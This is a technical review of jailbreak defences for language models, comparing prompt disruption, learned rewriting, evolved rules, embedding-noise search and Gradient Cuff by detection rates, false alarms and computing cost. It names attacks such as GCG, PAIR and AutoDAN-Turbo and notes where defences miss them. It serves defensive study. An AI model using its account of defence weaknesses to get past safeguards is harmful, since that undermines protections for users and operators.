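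Zhang and colleagues advise users to tune the mixture again for their own model. When they tested each disruption on its own against 100 attacks, detection rates were 2 to 13 percentage points higher with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5. However, all of those attacks had succeeded against GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o may have refused some of them outright, which JailGuard counts as a detection. The test included no harmless prompts, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate with GPT-4o.

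### Learning which rewriting suits which prompt

Semantic smoothing matches the disruption to each prompt without running a new search. Ji and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a policy, to choose among seven ways of rewriting a prompt, the same seven that disrupt-and-rectify smoothing uses for its repairs. The policy is fixed after training.

Choosing among the rewritings makes sense because each suits some prompts better than others. Correcting the spelling changes much of a GCG suffix but little of PAIR's fluent prose. A summary can remove part of the fictional setting that makes a PAIR prompt work, but it can also drop details from a harmless request, and it may leave much of an attack in place. In one of the paper's examples, the summary removed the premise that crime was legal in the story but kept the criminal character and the instruction to begin with a compliant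 phrase.

A ready-made sentence encoder turns the prompt into a vector, and a trainable layer turns the vector into seven probabilities, one for each rewriting. During training, the policy picks a rewriting according to these probabilities, the model answers the rewritten prompt, and the objective described above supplies a reward. Training makes well-rewarded choices more likely for similar prompts. To save time, training bases each reward on a single rewriting, although the finished defence takes a majority vote over several.

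The policy's training set had only 150 prompts: 50 from GCG, 50 from PAIR and 50 harmless instructions. The tests used different prompts and included an attack that was not used in training, AutoDAN, which refines hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. The table gives the results on Vicuna. Its last two columns measure usefulness: the share of formatting and similar instructions the model followed, and the share of its AlpacaEval answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older model.

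| Choice of rewriting | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | AutoDAN success (%) | Instructions followed (%) | Answers preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 100 | 100 | 46.8 | 86.9 |
| Random | 8 | 44 | 44 | 30.7 | 68.2 |
| Always summarise | 4 | 28 | 28 | 29.1 | 63.1 |
| Trained policy | 2 | 20 | 26 | 44.2 | 84.4 |

The policy did much better than random choice on every measure. Against attacks, it was only slightly better than always summarising. Each attack was tested on 50 requests, and the two methods differed by one request on AutoDAN and four on PAIR. As with JailGuard's mixture, tuning mostly helped users with harmless requests. Always summarising lowered the model's score on instructions by more than a third, while the policy lowered it very little.

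The policy preserved less usefulness on Llama 2. The model followed 31.1% of instructions with the policy, 44.7% without a defence and 21.9% with disruptions chosen at random. On GPT-3.5, the policy cut PAIR's success rate to 28%, compared with 38% for random choice, and reduced the share of instructions followed by only about two percentage points.

On Vicuna, the policy protected harmless users by favouring spelling and verb-tense changes for their prompts, which are much milder than the summarising and reformatting it favoured for jailbreaks. In effect, it had learned to tell the two groups apart, which could be a weakness because it may mistake an unfamiliar jailbreak for a harmless prompt. It would then probably choose a mild rewriting, and correcting the spelling alone left 52% of PAIR attacks working on Vicuna.

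The AutoDAN result is some evidence against this worry, but AutoDAN's prompts are readable text, like the PAIR prompts used in training. Semantic smoothing assumes that rewording breaks an attack, but more recently Pratap and colleagues concluded from an audit that this assumption fails for semantic jailbreaks.

### Evolving a rule from small parts

JailGuard and semantic smoothing choose from disruptions that people wrote. Kaška's thesis at Brno University of Technology instead uses genetic programming, a search method modelled on natural selection, to build the disruption. The resulting defence is called AlcaTRAz.

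*Evolving Robust Defenses*, Kaška's short paper on the same work, describes a rule made up of positions in the prompt, operations to perform there, and special characters to insert. An operation can put characters before the selected text, after it or on both sides. An accompanying poster shows the rule as a tree, which makes it easy to exchange branches between rules. The search is iterative.

1. Apply each candidate rule to a set of jailbreak prompts and send the results to the model.
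2. Have a second model, the judge, score each answer from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full harmful compliance.
3. Calculate each rule's fitness, which is higher when harmful compliance falls and lower when the rule makes prompts much longer.
4. Create new rules from existing ones through mutation, which changes part of a rule, and crossover, which combines parts of two rules.

The finished rule is deterministic, so the same prompt always gets the same changes. Applying it takes almost no computation and requires no access to the model's internals.

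The fitness function uses a penalty on length as a proxy for the effect on harmless prompts, on the theory that a rule that adds little text will do little damage. This is a weaker safeguard than the objective of Ji and colleagues, since a few characters added in the middle of a name or a number can change a question without making it much longer. Kaška did include harmless prompts in the final evaluation.

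That evaluation covered 22 attacks and 33 open models. The rule reduced the average compliance score by about a third, from 6.65 to 4.49. The share of answers scoring 0 to 2 rose from 6.1% to 50.1%, but 26.9% still scored 8 or more, down from 49.8%. On harmless prompts, the benign-response ratio was 87.8%, within 1.1 percentage points of the ratio without the defence.

Kaška also compared the rule with three other defences, using a score that adds the drop in harmful compliance to the change in benign responses. The rule came first in 73.4% of the combinations of model and attack. RA-LLM, the defence that drops random parts of a prompt, came first in 23.5%. These percentages do not show how large the margins were.

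The same judge, Gemma 3 12B, guided the search and graded the final results. Kaška chose this model because it agreed best with five human raters on 1,104 examples. A search can still exploit a judge's mistakes, for instance by favouring changes that lead to answers the judge underrates. Grading the final answers with a different judge, or having people rate a sample of them, would have been a stronger check.

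According to Kaška, a rule evolved on one model also worked on models that split text into tokens very differently. This is encouraging because JailGuard's settings are specific to a model. One possible reason for the difference is that AlcaTRAz does not compare the answers with a threshold, which would need readjusting for each model.

AlcaTRAz sends a single altered prompt to the model and returns the answer without raising an alarm, so it is a defence but not yet a detector. A defender could use it to detect jailbreaks by also running the original prompt and comparing the two answers, but the published results include no detection or false-alarm rate for that use.

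### A precedent from image recognition

Researchers tried a similar approach on image classifiers before applying it to jailbreaks. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels very slightly. One defence, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), makes several copies of the picture, applies random transformations such as blurring or rotation to each, and combines the classifier's predictions.

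Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, suspected that BaRT had looked strong because its developers had tested it with a weak attack. For many of BaRT's transformations, an attacker cannot calculate exactly how changing a pixel affects the classification, so the original tests used approximations. A rebuilt version of BaRT was 52% accurate under that kind of attack and 25% accurate when the attack used exact calculations wherever possible.

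BaRT's settings could have been the problem, so the researchers tried to build the strongest version they could. Each of the 33 transformations had a strength and a probability of use, which made up to 66 numbers to set. Even three possible values for each number would give about 3 × 10³¹ combinations, too many to test. They therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to estimate how good untried settings are likely to be, then tests a promising one. They optimised the classifier's accuracy under attack, which penalises settings that ruin the input, because the classifier still has to name the object correctly. Tuning a jailbreak defence by counting only refusals would not penalise those settings.

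The table shows the tuned defence's accuracy on two sets of pictures. Imagenette contains large photographs and CIFAR-10 very small ones.

| Attack | Imagenette accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04 | 81.12 |
| AutoAttack, a standard test | 85.46 | 61.13 |
| Usual attack on randomised defences | 70.79 | 33.83 |
| The researchers' stronger attack | 6.34 | 29.91 |

On Imagenette, attacks hardly mattered in the standard test, but a stronger attack, designed to get steadier estimates from the randomly transformed copies, left the defence almost useless. An older method, training the classifier on attacked pictures, kept 37% accuracy on the same set. On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack made much less difference, but the tuned defence was still much less accurate than the older method.

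Sitawarin and colleagues tuned the settings against their own stronger attack, so the failure was not simply due to using the wrong attack. Each trial required training a new network and then attacking it. To reduce the computation, they shortened the training, used fewer pictures and stopped the attack early. The full attack needed more than a thousand steps before the classifier's accuracy levelled off. The settings that worked best against the shortened attack failed against the full one.

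The figures don't transfer directly to jailbreak detectors, because text can't be adjusted as smoothly as pixels and many attackers can't see inside the model. But a defender who tunes against quick or outdated jailbreaks to save money may also end up with settings that fail against more persistent ones.

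## Searching for a disruption anew for each prompt

In most cases that JailGuard's fixed mixture got wrong, at least one of its disruptions would have given the right verdict. A detector can try to find the right disruption by searching again for each prompt. Lin and colleagues did this with embedding noise because their exhaustive survey had found no single noise strength that was safe to use for all jailbreaks.

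Their search starts with a few anchor embeddings, which belong to tokens that kept turning up in earlier successful disruptions of the same model.

### The algorithm, step by step

1. Take the embedding e of a token in the prompt. The detector works on the last token and on randomly chosen ones.
2. Pick an anchor embedding a and divide the path from e to a into four segments. With equal segments, the four disturbed embeddings are e + (k/4)(a − e), for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4.
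3. Put each disturbed embedding in place of e, run the model and check whether it refuses. If it does, flag the prompt as a jailbreak and stop.
4. If none of the four produces a refusal, repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next anchor.
5. When the anchors run out, pick a noise strength at random between −30 and +30, apply it and check the response again.
6. If the response is gibberish, the noise was too strong, so narrow the range before picking the next strength.
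7. Stop at the first refusal or when the search budget runs out. A prompt that never produced a refusal counts as harmless, and the model answers it in its original form.

At k = 4 the disturbed embedding is the anchor itself, so the fourth try amounts to swapping one token for another. A guided step towards an anchor generally changes every number in the embedding, while the noise in the survey mostly changed only one.

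The second stage picks strengths at random because refusals and unchanged answers alternate along the range. If every strength between 4 and 6 left a particular jailbreak working, a scan in steps of 0.05 would take 40 tries to cross that stretch, while a random search would probably land outside it on the next try.

### How the researchers found the anchors

Lin and colleagues ran a brute-force search over noise strengths on 30 jailbreak prompts to find anchors. The search took about one hour per prompt on a single consumer graphics card and produced around 1,000 disruptions that made the model refuse. For each disruption, they looked up the vocabulary token whose embedding was most similar to the disturbed embedding.

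Many of these tokens were the same as the original token, usually because the noise was weak. Most of the rest were the same few tokens, although the researchers had expected a spread across the vocabulary. For Llama 2 and Vicuna, the top three accounted for 52%, 27% and 11% of cases, about 90% in total. For Qwen 2.5, the top three accounted for 87%. These percentages presumably leave out the unchanged tokens, since only 4% to 6% of cases fall outside the five listed anchor tokens.

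The anchors have no obvious connection with refusal. Llama 2's include the word fragments "oH" and "irement", and Qwen 2.5's most common one is "aquarium". The researchers interpret them as signs of sensitive directions in the embedding space. However, a few tokens may happen to lie closest to most embeddings that have been strongly disturbed, whether or not the model refuses. Counting the nearest tokens for failed disruptions would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not include this count.

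Anchors depend on the model, so a defender has to find new ones for each model or reuse those of a closely related one. Llama 2 and Vicuna share a set, which the researchers attribute to their common tokenizer. Vicuna is also a further-trained version of Llama 2, so their embeddings are probably very similar. Anchors from Qwen 2.5 also worked on the newer Qwen3-8B, with what the paper calls an 87% defence success rate. The paper doesn't say which attacks this figure covers, or whether it counts prompts that would have failed without a defence, so it can't be compared with the detection rates for other models.

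### What the search counts compare

Lin and colleagues compared how many tries, on average, their random search and a brute-force search needed to reach the final detection rate and to reach 90% of it.

| Model | Brute force, full rate | Random search, full rate | Brute force, 90% of rate | Random search, 90% of rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.67 | 10.50 | 4.61 | 4.49 |
| Llama 2 | 5.68 | 2.65 | 1.57 | 1.28 |
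| Qwen 2.5 | 29.12 | 18.00 | 5.62 | 4.55 |

Random search needed 38% to 53% fewer tries than brute force to reach the full rate, but only 3% to 19% fewer to reach 90% of it. Its advantage is therefore mostly on the hardest prompts. If the 90% columns are averages over the jailbreaks that needed the fewest tries, the remaining tenth took an average of about 65 tries on Vicuna with random search and 155 with brute force. On Qwen 2.5, they took about 139 with random search and 241 with brute force.

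The table doesn't show how much the anchors help. Its brute-force search can hardly be the survey's scan of the full range, because 20 steps of 0.05 cover only one unit of strength. It may have used larger steps, or both methods may have begun with the anchors and differed only in the second stage. The second possibility would explain why the methods are so close at 90%, but would also mean that neither column shows how much work a search without anchors takes.

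The other evidence for the anchors is a graph showing that the detection rate climbs sharply over the first 16 tries, enough for four anchors with four steps each. But any search would catch the easiest jailbreaks first, so a steep start is weak evidence unless the graph also has a curve for random noise alone. The averages also seem to cover only jailbreaks that the search caught, whereas a harmless prompt normally uses up the whole budget.

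### Detection rates and false alarms

The table gives the share of successful jailbreaks that the detector flagged, followed by its false-alarm rates on two sets of ordinary instructions. The attackers in these tests did not adapt their prompts to the detector.

| Model | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | Random search attack (%) | I-FSJ (%) | AutoDAN-Turbo (%) | False alarms, AlpacaEval (%) | False alarms, IFEval (%) |
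|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 99 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 65 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 100 | 87 | 98 | 99 | 52 | 0 | 0 |

The detector caught at least 87% of jailbreaks from four of the attacks but missed between a third and a half of AutoDAN-Turbo's. AutoDAN-Turbo uses many strategies, so its prompts are probably less alike than those of the other attacks. The paper doesn't break its results down by strategy, so it is unclear which kinds of prompt the detector missed.

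Two of the perfect scores for Llama 2, those against GCG and PAIR, mean very little because these attacks rarely work on the model even without a defense. *JailbreakBench* (2024), which introduced one of the two benchmarks in these tests, reports that GCG succeeded on only 3% of its 100 requests to an undefended Llama 2 and that PAIR never succeeded. Lin and colleagues give the same rates. The 100% for GCG may therefore rest on three prompts and the 100% for PAIR on none. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, which presents RESTA, omits both attacks on Llama 2 for the same reason.

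Other results also come from small samples. If the AutoDAN-Turbo tests also used 100 requests, its 60% success rate on Qwen 2.5 means 60 jailbreaks, and the detector caught 31 of them. With so few jailbreaks, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 65%.

The false-alarm rates come from more prompts, 805 in AlpacaEval and 541 in IFEval, but these are mostly easy cases. JailbreakBench already includes a harder test, a set of 100 harmless requests that match the topics of its harmful ones, such as a request to describe businesses that have illegally misused charitable donations. According to *JailbreakBench*, undefended Vicuna refuses 9% of these requests and Llama 2 more than 60%. Lin and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for them.

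### Comparison with other defences

The next table compares the search with four other defences. Perplexity filtering blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as GCG's suffixes. Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and uses a safety model to check whether the full prompt or any shortened version is harmful. The last column gives the share of IFEval instructions that Vicuna followed.

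| Defence | AutoDAN-Turbo success, Vicuna (%) | AutoDAN-Turbo success, Llama 2 (%) | AutoDAN-Turbo success, Qwen 2.5 (%) | PAIR success, Vicuna (%) | Instructions followed, Vicuna (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 31 | 60 | 69 | 47.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 75 | 31 | 60 | 69 | 46.4 |
| SmoothLLM | 52 | 24 | 53 | 55 | 24.0 |
| RESTA | 44 | 20 | 49 | 30 | 27.5 |
| Erase-and-Check | 37 | 14 | 34 | 6 | 26.3 |
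| Noise search | 26 | 10 | 29 | 0 | 47.0 |

Noise search did best against both attacks and had almost no effect on harmless users, largely because a prompt that passes goes to the model unchanged. SmoothLLM and RESTA answer from disturbed copies of the prompt, so every user gets an answer affected by the disruption. Erase-and-Check came within four or five percentage points of noise search against AutoDAN-Turbo on Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, but it lowered Vicuna's score on instructions by more than 20 points.

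The table is somewhat unfair to RESTA. RESTA's figures match those in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, where PAIR's 30% success rate is a share of 82 collected attack prompts. The PAIR figures for no defence, the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM match those in *JailbreakBench*, which are shares of all 100 requests. As a share of 100 requests, the rate for RESTA would be about 25%. RESTA's instruction-following score also comes from the strongest noise that its developers listed for PAIR. With milder noise, Vicuna followed 44.4% of instructions and PAIR succeeded on 50% of the 82 prompts.

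A comparison with the same team's disrupt-and-rectify smoothing suggests that a per-prompt search isn't always worthwhile. That method changes and repairs ten copies of the prompt without looking for a particular disruption. Lin and colleagues report that, with a trained choice of repairs, it cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on Llama 2 to 1%, while noise search cut it to 10%. On Qwen 2.5, noise search did better, with 29% against 38%. The two papers give identical AutoDAN-Turbo results on these models for no defence, SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, so they probably used the same attack prompts. Neither paper explains why the better method differs between the two models.

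Lin and colleagues also tested two guard models, separate language models trained to recognise harmful content. Each range in the table covers the three protected models.

| Detector | PAIR caught, Vicuna (%) | PAIR caught, Qwen 2.5 (%) | AutoDAN-Turbo caught, Vicuna (%) | AutoDAN-Turbo caught, Llama 2 (%) | AutoDAN-Turbo caught, Qwen 2.5 (%) | False alarms, AlpacaEval (%) | False alarms, IFEval (%) |
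|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 74 | 61 | 49 | 32 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| GuardReasoner | 99 | 97 | 76 | 68 | 65 | 38 | 24 |
| Noise search | 100 | 87 | 65 | 68 | 52 | 0–1 | 0–2 |

Noise search caught many more jailbreaks than Llama Guard 3, with similar false-alarm rates. GuardReasoner caught more AutoDAN-Turbo prompts than noise search on two of the three models, but it also flagged 38% of AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions. That rate would make GuardReasoner useless as a filter, and the paper doesn't explain why it is so high. A fairer comparison would count the jailbreaks each of the two catches at the same false-alarm rate.

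### Does a suitable noise always exist?

In their exhaustive survey, Lin and colleagues always found a noise that made the model refuse a jailbreak, but never one that made it refuse a harmless prompt. The separation was less clean in their detection results, where the detector missed 32% to 48% of AutoDAN-Turbo's jailbreaks and flagged up to 2% of harmless prompts.

The word "always" describes a full scan on a sample of prompts, while the detector stops when its budget runs out, so some of the missed jailbreaks may have a suitable noise that the search didn't reach. The sample may also have been too small to include resistant jailbreaks. The paper doesn't give its size, but the brute-force runs that supplied the anchors included only six prompts per attack. If only 61% of AutoDAN-Turbo's jailbreaks had a suitable noise, all six prompts would still have one about 5% of the time.

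"Never" is also too strong, since a false-alarm rate of 2% on IFEval means about 11 harmless prompts were flagged. The model may have refused some of these even without noise, or the guided steps may have triggered refusals that the survey's noise did not.

Changing a model's internal activity can make it refuse a harmless prompt. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) showed this in *What Drives Representation Steering?* with three small open models, including Qwen3-8B. They averaged each model's internal activity over harmful and over harmless prompts, then added the difference while the model processed a harmless request. This change is designed to cause refusal and affects every token, so it is very different from random noise on one embedding. But the result means that the gap between jailbreaks and harmless prompts depends on which disruptions the detector tries, and a search that became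 too good at finding refusals would find them for harmless prompts too.

### Earlier evidence from Gradient Cuff

Another team's work supports a weaker claim, that it takes a smaller disruption to make a model refuse a jailbreak than a harmless prompt. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, added random noise to prompts' embeddings and found that the chance of a refusal changed much more steeply around malicious prompts. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which the model is unlikely to refuse harmless prompts with added noise, while the share of jailbreaks it answers falls quickly as the noise grows.

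Hu and colleagues built a detector that uses this difference. Like noise search, it makes new disruptions for each prompt, but it measures how steeply the refusal rate changes instead of looking for one disruption that works.

1. Ask the model to answer the original prompt ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Call the share of answers that are not refusals f(e). If f(e) is below 0.5, reject the prompt.
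2. Otherwise, draw ten random vectors u₁ to u₁₀. For each one, add 0.02 × uᵢ to the embedding of every token and collect ten more answers.
3. Calculate the slope in each direction, (f(e + 0.02uᵢ) − f(e)) / 0.02. Multiply each slope by its vector uᵢ and add up the results to get an estimated gradient.
4. Reject the prompt if the length of that gradient exceeds a threshold. The defender sets the threshold in advance on harmless prompts, to keep false alarms below a chosen rate such as 5%.

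Suppose the model answers a jailbreak nine times out of ten, but four times out of ten after a disruption. The slope in that direction is (0.4 − 0.9) / 0.02 = −25. If the model answers a harmless prompt ten times out of ten both before and after the disruption, the slope is zero. With only ten responses per estimate, one chance refusal shifts the slope by 5, so the threshold must allow for random variation.

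The method uses at most 10 × 11 = 110 model runs. On six attacks, it rejected 88.3% of malicious prompts for Llama 2 and 74.3% for Vicuna, with false-alarm rates of 2.2% and 3.4%, respectively. The rejection rates include malicious prompts that the model would usually have refused anyway, so they don't measure how often the method detects successful jailbreaks. The first step alone rejected 69.8% of malicious prompts for Llama 2 and 29.6% for Vicuna, and the slope test caught a little over 60% of the rest on both models.

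Gradient Cuff lets the defender set the false-alarm rate directly, and it doesn't treat a single refusal as decisive. Noise search can stop after one try when a jailbreak is easy to disrupt, but the defender can adjust its false-alarm rate only indirectly, by changing the maximum number of tries.

### Models seen only through their answers

For hosted models, Lin and colleagues run the search on an open model as a stand-in. They replace each disturbed embedding with the nearest token in the vocabulary, convert that token into a word and put the word into the original prompt. If the hosted model refuses the altered prompt, the detector flags the original.

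This worked poorly with one altered prompt per original. Converting the disturbed embeddings back to tokens probably discards many useful disruptions, because weak noise often leaves the original token nearest, so the prompt doesn't change. In the many-try version, the search continues after its first success and collects several disruptions. It also uses several nearby tokens for each disturbed embedding instead of only the nearest. A refusal of any altered prompt flags the original.

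| Hosted model | PAIR, one try (%) | PAIR, many tries (%) | AutoDAN-Turbo, one try (%) | AutoDAN-Turbo, many tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33 | 71 | 18 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 27 | 83 | 22 | 76 |

The many-try version also caught 68% of I-FSJ jailbreaks on GPT-4.1 and 79% on Gemini 2.5. The paper gives no results for GCG or the random search attack on either model.

The researchers also tried this on the open models, using the same model as both stand-in and target. Converting the noise into words loses precision and, as one would expect, detection fell for most attacks. On Vicuna, for example, detection of PAIR fell from 100% to 72%. However, detection of AutoDAN-Turbo rose on all three models.

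| Model | AutoDAN-Turbo caught, noise on embeddings (%) | AutoDAN-Turbo caught, converted to words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 65 | 75 |
| Llama 2 | 68 | 85 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 52 | 71 |

The word-based results appear to come from the many-try version, so the extra tries may explain the gain. Whole-word changes may also work better than noise on AutoDAN-Turbo's fluent prompts. In either case, a change to the text could break some of the jailbreaks that the direct search missed.

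Lin and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for any of the transfer tests, so it is unclear whether the higher detection rates are an improvement. Each extra altered prompt gives a harmless request another chance to be refused. The stand-in model may limit these false alarms, because the detector passes on only disruptions that made the stand-in refuse, and few should do so for ordinary requests. This protection would be weakest for harmless requests on sensitive subjects. A cautious stand-in such as Llama 2 refuses many of them even without noise, so almost every disruption would count as a success and go on to the hosted model.

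## Setting the search budget: computing cost against false alarms

A larger search budget catches more jailbreaks, but it uses more computing and raises more false alarms. Nearly all prompts are harmless on most services, so most of the extra computing and false alarms come from ordinary users' prompts.

### One-off costs and costs per prompt

The one-off work takes modest spending and computing time, and neither grows with the number of people who use the service. Zhang and colleagues used more than 500 million paid tokens for JailGuard's experiments, which covered 12 rival defences as well as JailGuard's own tuning. That is roughly $1,300 at the GPT-3.5 prices they quote. Lin and colleagues took about 30 hours on one graphics card to find the anchors for noise search.

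JailGuard uses 3,600 to 4,000 tokens per prompt when it makes eight altered copies, which costs about one cent. A service with a million prompts a day would spend about $10,000 a day on detection, exceeding the cost of all the experiments in little more than three hours.

Each answer takes one to two seconds. If the model processes all eight copies in one batch, the user waits no longer than that, but the batch needs more memory. In a simulation on MiniGPT-4, each copy added 0.49 GB of memory, and eight copies increased the model's memory use by 25.2%.

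The number of model runs only roughly predicts how long they take. In Lin and colleagues' test of disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, ten copies increased the running time 11-fold, from 0.7 to 7.7 seconds. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested SmoothLLM with ten extra runs per prompt, and the time for the whole test rose only fourfold, from 394 to 1,568 seconds. Differences in batching and answer length could explain the gap.

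### Harmless prompts use up the budget

Noise search stops early only if it finds a refusal, so it normally spends its whole budget on a harmless prompt.

Suppose the budget is 50 tries, one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and the search needs ten tries to detect it. A thousand prompts then take 999 × 50 + 10 = 49,960 tries, or about 50 extra model calls per prompt.

Detecting jailbreaks in fewer tries therefore saves almost nothing overall. On Vicuna, Lin and colleagues' random search needed about nine fewer tries per detected jailbreak than brute force. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, that saves about 0.009 tries per prompt, while lowering the budget from 50 to 40 tries saves about ten.

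A smaller budget misses more attacks. Lin and colleagues report that the detection rate reaches 90% with 50 tries and keeps rising as the budget grows to 300. The extra 250 tries catch some of the remaining jailbreaks, but the detector would also have to run them on nearly every harmless prompt.

A majority vote can finish early on harmless prompts. With ten copies, the result is certain after six acceptances, so the detector can skip the other four. Under the single-refusal rule, the detector must run all fifty tries before it can clear a prompt, because the last one might produce a refusal.

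### Making each try cheaper

A refusal often shows in the first few words, so the detector can cut each answer short. Fifty 20-token answers contain 1,000 tokens, as many as two ordinary 500-token answers.

A comparison in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much this can save. On Llama 2, SmoothLLM and RA-LLM (the defence that drops random parts of a prompt) both ran the model about ten times per prompt. SmoothLLM took 19.7 seconds and RA-LLM took 4.1, probably because RA-LLM generated less text for each copy. RA-LLM could have sampled up to 20 copies, but it stopped early when its decision rate reached a threshold.

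Some warning signals need longer answers. JailGuard's disagreement score needs enough text to compare, and a detector that checks only the opening words may miss a refusal that follows a polite start.

The model also has to read each disturbed prompt, which can take longer than writing 20 tokens if the prompt is long. Because language models process text from left to right, they can reuse stored calculations for everything before the first changed token and only have to process the rest again. Disturbing the last token therefore takes less computation than disturbing an earlier one, and it was also the most effective choice in Lin and colleagues' survey.

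Batching shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation, and it makes early stopping less useful. With batches of eight, if an attack produces its first refusal on the tenth try, the search still runs 16 tries. Memory also limits batch size. At MiniGPT-4's rate of 0.49 GB per copy, 50 copies would need about 24.5 GB, more than one and a half times as much as the model itself.

### How repeated tries raise the false-alarm rate

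Let p be the single-try refusal rate of a harmless prompt, and B the search budget. The chance that one try passes without a refusal is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the chance that all B pass is (1 − p)^B. Under the single-refusal rule, the false-alarm rate is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^B.

The same formula gives the detection rate for jailbreaks with a single-try refusal rate of α.

| Single-try refusal rate | Flagged within 10 tries (%) | Within 50 tries (%) | Within 300 tries (%) |
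|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 11.3 |
| 0.002 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 45.2 |
| 0.01 | 9.6 | 39.5 | 95.1 |
| 0.05 | 40.1 | 92.3 | almost 100 |

The first row could describe harmless prompts, and the last two could describe jailbreaks that are hard to disrupt. Raising the budget from 50 to 300 would more than double the detection rate for jailbreaks with an α of 0.01, but it would also raise the false alarm rate from 2% to 11%.

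The formula also gives the largest number of tries that a false-alarm limit allows. With p = 0.0004, a limit of 0.1% allows two tries and a limit of 0.05% allows one. A per-prompt search with dozens of tries can meet such limits only if harmless prompts almost never trigger a refusal.

The value 0.0004 is an illustration, chosen because it gives a false-alarm rate of 2% at 50 tries. That is the highest rate Lin and colleagues report, for Llama 2 on IFEval. Their table has one false-alarm rate per model and test set, so it doesn't show how the rate changes with the budget.

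In practice, some harmless prompts are more likely than others to draw a refusal. Suppose that 98% never draw one, and the other 2% draw one on a fifth of tries. The detector would flag almost all of that 2% within 50 tries, and another 250 tries would add almost no false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 2% at 50 tries could therefore become anything from 2% to about 11% at 300. This range assumes that each try on a given prompt has the same independent chance of a refusal. That is doubtful for noise search, because its early tries move towards anchors and its later ones are random.

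A defender can measure directly how the search budget affects false alarms by running the search on many harmless prompts with the largest budget available and recording when the model first refuses each one. One run gives the false-alarm rate for every smaller budget.

### JailGuard with 2 to 32 copies

Zhang and colleagues tested how the number of copies affects JailGuard. They used only 1,000 text prompts and 200 image prompts, because generating 32 answers for every prompt in their collection would have required billions of tokens.

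As the number of copies rose from 2 to 32, the tuned mixture's detection rate rose from 66.25% to 100% on text and from 60% to 100% on images. But for most disruptions, accuracy peaked at 6 to 14 copies and then fell, because the detector flagged more and more harmless prompts.

One of those prompts asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole. More than 70% of the copies produced the same short answer. But with enough copies, a few answers worded the same fact very differently, and the disagreement score reached 0.11, above the threshold of 0.02.

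Accuracy fell furthest with synonyms and translation, which change the prompt most. In some cases it dropped below 76.9%, SmoothLLM's best result in this test. If the sample had the same mix of attacks and harmless prompts as the full collection, and the detector missed no attacks, it must have flagged more than 38% of harmless prompts in those cases.

JailGuard doesn't follow the single-refusal formula exactly, because each answer affects the score less when there are more answers. In the invented example used earlier, one refusal among three answers gave a divergence of 0.115. With the same similarities, one refusal among eight answers gives 0.060, and one among 32 gives 0.017, which is just below the threshold. A single odd answer may therefore push the score over the threshold with eight copies but not with 32. Detection and false alarms still rose in the test, presumably because larger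 sets of answers often contained several odd ones or a very different one.

Zhang and colleagues recommend eight copies by default and four to six when computing is scarce. Those numbers suit a threshold of 0.02 and a dataset in which 40% of prompts are attacks. A service that receives few attacks would need to choose the threshold and the number of copies together, starting from the false-alarm rate it can accept.

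### What a majority vote needs

A detector that takes a majority vote can use more copies without raising more false alarms, but the vote is reliable only when the model refuses most disrupted copies of a jailbreak.

In their paper on disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, Lin and colleagues derive a condition for the vote to succeed. Let N be the number of copies, α the single-try refusal rate of the jailbreak, and ε the acceptable chance that the vote fails. The vote stops the jailbreak with a probability of at least 1 − ε if

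α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

The 1/2 is the share of refusals that the vote needs. The square root term is a safety margin for chance variation, and it shrinks as the number of copies grows. This margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value.

For ε = 0.05, ln(1/ε) is about 3.00. With ten copies, the margin is √(3.00/20) = 0.39, so α must be at least 0.89. With 50 copies, the margin is √(3.00/100) = 0.17, and the minimum α falls to 0.67.

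The condition is sufficient but not necessary. By exact calculation, with ties counted as refusals as in the paper, an α of about 0.70 gives a 95% chance of success with ten copies, and about 0.60 is enough with 50. For fewer than six copies, the formula requires an impossible α above 1, but a vote can still work.

The next table compares the two rules for independent copies.

| Single-try refusal rate | Majority of 10 (%) | Majority of 50 (%) | Any refusal in 10 (%) | Any refusal in 50 (%) |
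|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | almost 0 | 65 | 99 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 10 | 99 | almost 100 |
| 0.6 | 83 | 94 | almost 100 | almost 100 |

Extra copies make the vote more likely to stop a jailbreak when α is above one half, and less likely when α is well below it. If a jailbreak draws refusals on 40% of copies, the vote has a 37% chance of stopping it with 10 copies but only a 10% chance with 50.

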